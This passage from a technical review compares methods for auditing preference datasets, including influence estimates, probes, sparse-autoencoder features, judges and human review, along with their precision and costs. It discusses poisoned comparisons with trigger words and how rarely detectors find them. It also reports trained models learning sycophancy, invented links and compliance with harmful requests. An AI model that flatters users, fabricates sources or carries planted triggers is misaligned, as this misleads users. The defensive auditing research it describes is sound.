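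Jiao and colleagues found no method that was best at everything. They also tested training data selection, which aims to find the most useful examples instead of the unsafe ones. For fine-tuning, comparing activations again did better than comparing gradients on all three target tasks. But gradient methods were better at tracing false facts to their source after the researchers altered the examples so that matching words no longer revealed it.

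### Describing a dataset without naming a fault

The methods above require the auditor to suspect a particular fault beforehand. Two recent methods instead list what a preference dataset rewards. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a long list of numbers, such as a model's activations, as a combination of a few features. Many of these features match something a person can describe, such as emoji use.

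*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) converts the two responses in each comparison to text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features of these differences, about four of which are active in a typical comparison. A language model describes each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

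The features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, so they captured about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. In a dataset where annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the comparison's active features, versus 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

The features also revealed a conflict between datasets. In Anthropic-HH, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points. In LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the strongest effect Movva and colleagues found there. A developer who mixed the two datasets would train a model on contradictory preferences. Relabelling the harmful LMArena comparisons picked out by the refusal feature improved a reward model's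 safety score by 37%, with no loss in overall performance.

This method is poorly suited to finding factual errors. Text embeddings probably don't record whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively right answers. The method also describes what annotators preferred, which isn't always what a model learns.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, come closer to predicting what a model will learn, because they take the features from the model about to be trained. For groups of similar comparisons in OLMo 3's preference data, they measured which features were more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. They then ran DPO on a Llama model and checked whether the same features had become more common in its responses. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation (R²) in how much the features changed.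 For particular kinds of prompt, the figure fell to 58%, partly because some of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

Both figures describe responses to prompts from the training data, so they may be lower for new kinds of prompts. R² can also be high mostly because of common features such as formatting, even when rare behaviours are predicted badly.

Still, the method turned up several faults. Some comparisons rewarded compliance with harmful requests disguised as fiction, and DPO did make the model less safe. Others rewarded link-filled responses to sensitive questions, and the trained model almost always invented its links. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own account of the work, also describes a group of comparisons that an auditor would be unlikely to write a rubric for. They involved stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the chosen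 responses wrote the scene while the rejected ones declined.

The method also found a narrow kind of sycophancy. After DPO, the model praised users who asked grand but meaningless questions about physics, though it was barely more sycophantic than before on general tests. This is consistent with the failed searches for OLMo 3's sycophancy, which concerned a different behavior, abandoning correct answers.

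Finding these groups didn't always make them easy to fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of the narrow behaviours, including the physics flattery and the invented links, by changing the data or the training loss. The best treatment reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the links. DPO still made the model more willing to write the offensive fan fiction after those stories were removed from the preference data. The supervised fine-tuning data contained many more such stories, and DPO may have strengthened what the model had learned from them.

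The researchers had more success with safety. The most consistent treatment changed the reward rather than the data, so that the model gained less from complying with harmful requests. Ai2 (2026), the institute that built OLMo and its preference data, describes how the team traced part of the safety problem to individual comparisons. The team could do this because Ai2 publishes its data and checkpoints. If a company publishes neither, an outside auditor could not use any of the methods in this section.

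The methods differ in what they need before they can start:

| Method | What the auditor must supply | Does a model have to train on the data first? |
|---|---|---|
| Data map | Nothing beyond the labels | Yes |
| Influence estimate | A trusted target set | Yes |
| Concept Influence | A direction for the trait, and test prompts | Yes |
| Xiao and Aranguri's probe | A behaviour, and prompts that bring it out | Yes |
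| Persona vector | A description of the trait | No |
| Language-model judge | A rubric | No |
| Feature descriptions | Nothing, but somebody must decide which features are faults | No |

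## How do precision and cost compare with manual review?

People can reread the comparisons instead of using any of the methods above. Reading is slow, so a detector is worth running if reviewers find more faults per hour by following its ranking than by picking comparisons at random.

### A survey of the original labels

Min and colleagues measured this on Anthropic-HH. They trained reward models on the same 15,000-comparison sets as in their flipping experiments, but left the labels unaltered, and ranked the comparisons by influence. Four people, two of them co-authors, then read the 100 comparisons ranked most harmful and 100 random ones. For each, they chose the more helpful and honest response or called a tie, without seeing the recorded label. A comparison counted as mislabelled if they preferred the response that the dataset marks as rejected.

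| Target set | Comparisons read | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie | Reviews per mislabelled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, helpful responses | 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Short, helpful responses | 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 | 7.7 |
| Helpful responses without sycophancy | 100 most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Helpful responses without sycophancy | 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 | 3.0 |

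Reviewers found errors 3.6 times as fast as by random reading with the length target, but only 1.7 times as fast with the sycophancy target, because the random sample already contained so many errors. The samples are small, so the true speed-ups could plausibly be from 2 to 6 times for length and from 1.2 to 2.3 times for sycophancy.

The two random samples differ because they come from different parts of Anthropic-HH. The sycophancy experiment used conversations with models that had already undergone extensive RLHF. Excluding ties, the reviewers rejected 36% of the random labels in that experiment. Bai and colleagues found a similar rate of disagreement, 37%, between Anthropic's crowdworkers and its researchers, so many of these "errors" may be ordinary differences of opinion.

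The reviewers couldn't see the labels, but the two who were authors could sometimes have guessed them. They knew what the method was supposed to find, and a comparison that ranks high with the length target usually has a long chosen response and a short rejected one. Min and colleagues don't report how often the four reviewers agreed with one another.

They also asked which response was better, not whether the label rewards flattery. In one comparison they list as mislabelled, a user says they researched online and confirmed the assistant's answer about which of two banks is older. The chosen reply begins "Wow, thanks for doing that research", and in the rejected one the assistant says it is glad to have clarified the question. Neither reply is misleading. Some of the 36 labels that the reviewers accepted may reward flattery more than this one does.

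The survey does not measure recall, because nobody read the other 14,800 or so comparisons in each training set, but the random samples allow a rough estimate. If 13% of the length training set is mislabelled, it contains about 1,950 errors, and the top 100 comparisons included 47 of them, or 2.4%. The same calculation gives 1.1% for sycophancy. Precision must also fall further down the list, because it approaches that of random reading as more of the list is read.

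### What base rates do to the flags

The flipping experiments show how fast precision falls, because there Min and colleagues knew which labels they had changed. In the sycophancy experiment, they had flipped 626 of the 15,000 labels. At the threshold that caught 80% of the flips, influence correctly left alone 48.9% of the other comparisons, and so flagged 51.1% of them:

flips flagged = 0.80 × 626 ≈ 501

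other comparisons flagged = 0.511 × 14,374 ≈ 7,345

precision = 501 / (501 + 7,345) ≈ 6.4%

A reviewer using influence to find four fifths of the sycophancy flips would have to read more than half the dataset, finding one flip per 16 examples compared with one per 24 when reading at random. For length, precision at the same recall is about 14%, and the reviewer reads 37% of the dataset. Using the model's confidence instead of influence gives a precision of 4.7% for sycophancy, barely above the base rate of 4.2%.

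These figures are far below the survey's 55%, partly because the survey covered only the very top of the ranking and counted every label the reviewers rejected, not only deliberate flips.

The same arithmetic has a simpler form in odds:

odds that a flagged comparison is faulty = odds that any comparison is faulty × (recall / false-alarm rate)

The last factor depends on the detector and the threshold. For sycophancy at 80% recall, it is 0.80 / 0.511, or about 1.6. For the survey's top 100 under the length target, it is about 5.9, since the odds rose from 13:87 to 47:53. If 0.5% of a dataset's comparisons were planted, the lowest rate that Rando and Tramèr tested, a factor of 5.9 would give a precision of about 3%, or one planted comparison in 34 reviews, even if influence worked as well on planted comparisons as it did on length.

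A high score on a balanced test can therefore mean very little. Rosser and Lee tested their detectors on a mixture in which half the documents contained reckless financial advice. The table holds each detector's recall and false-alarm rate constant and varies only the share of bad documents.

| Detector | Precision when 50% are bad (measured) | When 5% are bad | When 0.5% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
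| Language-model judge | 97% | 65% | 15% |
| Probe | 76% | 15% | 1.6% |
| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 11% | 1.2% |

When 50% of the documents are bad, the probe's precision is about four fifths of the judge's. When 5% are bad, a reviewer following the probe would read more than four times as many documents for each bad one as a reviewer following the judge. The gap widens because the false-alarm rate matters much more than recall when faults are rare, and the probe wrongly removed 1,417 of the 6,000 harmless documents, against 163 for the judge. A stricter threshold for rare faults would raise precision and lower recall, but the published counts cover only one threshold per detector.

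### How reliable is the reviewer?

All these calculations treat a reviewer's verdict as the truth. Nobody has measured how accurate reviewers are on preference labels, because that would require known correct labels. Researchers usually measure agreement between people instead, which is mostly between 60% and 80% for a choice between two responses. Sycophancy seems especially hard to agree on. When two researchers working with Min and colleagues rated 100 responses for it, their kappa was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa between the people and the language models was 0.32.

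Random mistakes by reviewers make a detector look worse than it is. Leaving out ties, the survey's reviewers rejected 55% of the labels flagged under the length target and 16% of the random ones. If reviewers give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, whatever the comparison, the share they reject is

0.9 × (true error rate) + 0.1 × (1 − true error rate)

Solving for the true error rates gives about 57% for the flagged labels and 7% for the random ones. Errors would then be nearly eight times as common among flagged labels as among random ones, rather than three and a half times. Most of the "errors" in the random sample would be reviewers' mistakes. The correction would lower that ratio instead of raising it if reviewers make more mistakes on flagged comparisons than on others, for example because the flagged ones are closer calls.

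Having several people review each comparison helps only with random mistakes. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But if they all prefer confident answers, adding reviewers won't stop them from approving confident falsehoods. The survey's instructions copied those Anthropic gave the original crowdworkers, so its reviewers could repeat the crowdworkers' biases instead of correcting them. An auditor who suspects sycophancy would learn more by asking reviewers whether the user was right and whether the response said so.

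Reviewers also need to be able to record that both responses are bad or that the two are tied. Yeh and Li looked at Anthropic-HH comparisons on which their GPT-4o judge and their panel of six reward models disagreed, and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality. When both were harmful, the judge still had to pick one, so it kept the comparison about half the time. The reward models tended to split their votes, which made removal more likely. People who must choose between two bad responses have the same difficulty as the judge.

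Some faults are also visible only across many comparisons. A reviewer who read all 260,000 comparisons behind OLMo 3's rise in sycophancy would probably have approved nearly all of them. A reviewer may notice that a planted comparison has an odd label, but is unlikely to recognise the trigger word without seeing it in dozens of others.

### Prices and running times

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about $0.67 per sample for human preference annotation, which is equivalent to two minutes of work at $20 an hour. An expert's review of a proof or a medical question would cost more. Ten minutes at $100 an hour, for example, comes to about $16.70.

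A language-model judge costs a few tenths of a cent per comparison. Yeh and Li estimate that judging the 160,000 training comparisons in Anthropic-HH with GPT-4o would cost about $350, or $0.0022 each, assuming at most 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of input and 20 of output per comparison. A judge that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would cost about $0.01 per comparison at the same prices, still a small fraction of the cost of human review.

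The remaining methods need graphics processors (GPUs). In the table below, every GPU-hour costs $2.50, the rate that Xiao and Aranguri at Goodfire use for an H100. This is probably too low for the newer H200 and too high for the older RTX A6000. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, except the public reward models, which range from 3 to 70 billion.

| Method | Source of the figure | GPU-hours per 100,000 comparisons | Cost per 100,000 |
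|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe, once built | Goodfire | 3 (H100) | $8 |
| Data map, five checkpoints | Estimate from Yeh and Li | Under 7 (H200) | Under $16 |
| Influence with compressed gradients | Min and colleagues | 11 (probably one RTX A6000) | $28 |
| Held-out difficulty, six half-data models | Estimate from Yeh and Li | Under 15 (H200) | Under $38 |
| Votes of six public reward models | Yeh and Li | Under 15 (H200) | Under $38 |
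| Influence with DataInf, uncompressed | Min and colleagues | 29 (same hardware) | $72 |
| LESS, adapted to DPO | Goodfire | 34 (H100) | $85 |
| Reward gap, eight models | Yeh and Li | Under 40 (H200) | Under $100 |
| GPT-5-mini judge | Goodfire | – | $132 |
| GPT-4o judge | Yeh and Li | – | $219 |
| One human reviewer | Lee and colleagues | – | $67,000 |

The data map adds little compute because the developer is training the model anyway, so the only extra work is scoring the dataset at each checkpoint. The two estimates rest on the reward-gap experiment, which took under 12 hours on four H200s to train eight models on 160,000 comparisons, and under 4 more hours to score the dataset with all eight. Held-out difficulty needs six models, but each trains on half the data, so together they use as much compute as three ordinary training runs. Gao and colleagues estimate that reproducing Selective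 DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 8 H100-hours, but they don't say which of their datasets this covers.

Computing gradients takes nearly all the time in influence estimation. Min and colleagues needed 11.1 hours to compute and compress the gradients of 100,000 comparisons, and then 92 seconds to calculate the influences. DataInf took 28.8 hours because it has to compute the gradients at least twice. Uncompressed gradients are too big to keep, at 160 megabytes each and 15.6 terabytes in total. Compression shrinks each one to 256 kilobytes and the total to 24.4 gigabytes, with very little loss of accuracy. In the sycophancy experiment, the compressed and uncompressed estimates had a correlation of 0.93, with AUCs of 0.711 and 0.715.

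These rows aren't strictly comparable because the texts differ in length. Yeh and Li cut every text off at 512 tokens, while Rosser and Lee allowed up to 8,192 tokens per fine-tuning document. Their EK-FAC run on 25,000 documents took about two hours on eight H200s, which is about 64 GPU-hours, or $160, per 100,000 documents.

Even so, every automated method in the table costs less than 1% as much per comparison as one human review. The cheapest and most expensive methods differ by about $210 per 100,000 comparisons, the price of 315 human reviews. If people are going to review the flagged comparisons, a small gain in precision saves more money than switching to a cheaper detector.

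### Costs outside the table

The probe's $8 cost covers only running it. To build it, Xiao and Aranguri wrote 8,000 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they sampled 100 responses with the added formatting instruction and 100 without it, from both the pre-DPO and post-DPO models. GPT-5-mini graded all 3.2 million responses. Their judge baseline graded 756,000 responses for $500, so at the same price per response, the grading alone would have cost around $2,100. The search produced 150 usable prompts. Once the probe exists, it costs a tenth as much as its alternatives, as Goodfire says, but for a single behaviour in a single dataset, the judge was probably cheaper overall. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts as its target set, so it has the same hidden cost. A smaller search might have been enough, since the probe is only an average of 150 vectors.

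Influence methods need a trusted target set, which is much cheaper to review than the full dataset. About 50 to 100 comparisons were enough for Min and colleagues, so reading each one carefully once would cost less than $70.

Some of the reported computation is avoidable. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias write that the computation needed to estimate influence limited them to one small dataset of about 8,500 comparisons. Their published algorithm solves for H⁻¹ · g(target) separately for each of 100 validation comparisons, going through all the training gradients each time. But they ranked the training comparisons only by their average influence across those 100. Because the influence formula is linear in the target's gradient, averaging the 100 gradients first and solving once would give the same ranking, apart from numerical error, with about a hundredth of the computation.

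An auditor who wants to show that the flagged comparisons caused a fault must also retrain the model without them. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO in under 1.5 hours on four H200s, after a supervised stage of under 2 hours. A fair test compares this removal with random removal, preferably with three runs of each because results vary. Six DPO runs take up to 36 GPU-hours, or $90, and repeating the supervised stage each time raises this to $210. Both figures are much lower than the cost of human reading but higher than the cost of most of the rankings in the table. They would be many times higher for a model as large as those companies release.

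Measuring a small effect requires a large test set. The best gain that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias saw from pruning was 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size, an auditor would need about 16,000 test comparisons if the models trained with and without pruning made unrelated mistakes. Fewer are enough in practice because both models are tested on the same comparisons. Having people label 16,000 comparisons would cost about $10,700, far more than running the detection method.

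### A budget for one million comparisons

The table below applies these prices to a dataset of a million comparisons. It assumes that reviewers would reject 13% of the labels overall, as in the survey's random sample for length, and 47% of those ranked in the top 0.67% by influence. That top share corresponds to 100 of the survey's 15,000 comparisons. Nobody has tested whether the ranking is as precise on a larger dataset.

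| Plan | Human reviews | Total cost | Rejected labels found | Cost per label found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything once | 1,000,000 | $670,000 | 130,000 | $5.15 |
| Random audit | 1,000 | $670 | 130 | $5.15 |
| Rank by influence, read the top 0.67% | 6,667 | $4,700 | 3,100 | $1.50 |

Reading everything would take over 33,000 hours, and a majority of three reviewers would cost $2 million.

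The random audit finds almost none of the errors, but it's the only cheap plan that estimates how many there are, here to within about 2 percentage points. An auditor should probably do it first, because every later calculation needs the base rate it gives. A random audit offers little protection against an attacker. Even if reviewers would recognise any planted comparison on sight, finding none in 1,000 random reviews lets the auditor be 95% confident only that less than 0.3% of the dataset is planted, which could still be almost 3,000 comparisons.

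Ranking comparisons before review saves a lot of reading. Reviewers sampling at random would have to read about 24,000 comparisons, at a cost of $16,000, to find the same 3,100 labels. The ranking takes 111 GPU-hours, or about $280, plus the cost of training a reward model. But reviewing this short list finds only 2.4% of the rejected labels. With the detector from the sycophancy experiment and the same rate of flips, finding 80% of them would take about 523,000 reviews and cost $350,000, nearly as much as full review.

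Human review of the flags may not be worth paying for if the only goal is a cleaner dataset. Deleting the top 6,667 flagged examples unread would remove 3,100 labels that reviewers would have rejected, 1,000 ties and about 2,500 labels that they would have accepted. Reviewing them all costs about $4,500, while paying annotators to label 2,500 new comparisons costs about $1,700, not counting the prompts and responses. Review may still be worthwhile because the 2,500 acceptable labels aren't a random sample. If they include most of a minority's preferences on some subject, new labels from the usual annotators won't replace them. Reviewers can also notice why labels are wrong, which may point to one annotator, one source or one badly worded instruction.

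A judge can score all one million comparisons for $1,300 to $2,200, about the price of 2,000 to 3,300 human reviews. An auditor with a budget for human review can therefore usually afford to run a judge too, and have people review the comparisons that both the judge and the influence ranking flag. This should raise precision if the two methods make different mistakes, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do on preference data.

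### Larger models, larger datasets, more behaviours

The cost of every method in the table grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons and the length of their texts. For methods that run a model locally, it also grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. A data map or a probe needs only a forward pass over each text, which takes about a third as much computation as a gradient.

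The storage needed for an uncompressed gradient grows with the number of trainable weights, while a compressed one can stay at 256 kilobytes. However, compressing to a fixed size discards more information as the model grows, and Min and colleagues tested only one model size.

A smaller stand-in model reduces the computation needed if it ranks the comparisons in a similar order. Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on comparisons ordered by the held-out loss of a 3-billion-parameter model. This helped, but slightly less than using the larger model's own ranking. The smaller model saved a bit more than half the computation. A small stand-in would save much more for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but whether its ranking would still be useful is unknown.

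The methods differ most when an auditor wants to check for many behaviours. A data map doesn't target a specific behaviour, so it costs the same however many the auditor wants to check for, but it can't tell them apart. Running a judge with a separate rubric for each of ten behaviours costs ten times as much as running it with one. Putting all ten into one prompt is cheaper, but the judge might check each one less thoroughly.

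Once gradients are stored, each further question takes little extra computation. By Min and colleagues' figures, DataInf would take 288 hours to run ten target sets one after another on 100,000 comparisons. Compressed gradients reduce this to about 11.4 hours (11.1 hours plus ten calculations of 92 seconds each), plus a few minutes per target set to compute its gradients. An auditor can also store activations, so that each new behaviour requires only building a probe. If each comparison's vector has 4,096 four-byte numbers, the vectors for Goodfire's 378,000 comparisons take up about 6 gigabytes.

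These savings apply to one trained model. Gradients and activations change when the developer trains a new one, so the auditor has to compute them again. Verdicts on labels from a judge or a human reviewer don't depend on the trained model, so the developer can reuse them for as long as the dataset is in use.

Each behaviour needs its own retraining run because each has its own list of comparisons to remove. Rosser and Lee tested removing progressively more documents for only one behaviour and one detector, because each curve took over two hours to produce, even with LoRA and 1% of the data.

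### No direct comparison

No published study seems to compare data maps, forgetting counts and influence estimates on the same preference data. Min and colleagues come closest by testing influence estimates against confidence measured once, after training. The other tests on preference data seem to cover at most one of these three methods.

Inspired by *Dataset Cartography*, Lee and colleagues map each prompt by the average and variance of its responses' quality scores, rather than by training dynamics. The scores can come from a judge, a reward model or the responses' similarity to an answer by GPT-4o. The similarity method costs about $0.005 per sample and requires no training on the dataset. Lee and colleagues recommend training on the third of the data whose responses have high average scores and low variance. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 17.5% to 25.2% with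 SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. With DPO, the win rate was 17.7%, slightly below the 18.2% for the full dataset. The experiment compares ways of choosing useful data, so it doesn't show which method finds the most wrong labels.

Comparing the methods directly would be inexpensive. An experimenter could rank one dataset separately with a data map, forgetting counts, influence and a judge, take the top 500 comparisons from each ranking, add 500 random ones, and shuffle them so that reviewers can't tell how each was chosen. Three reviews of each of the 2,500 comparisons would cost about $5,000, and the four rankings would add a few hundred dollars.
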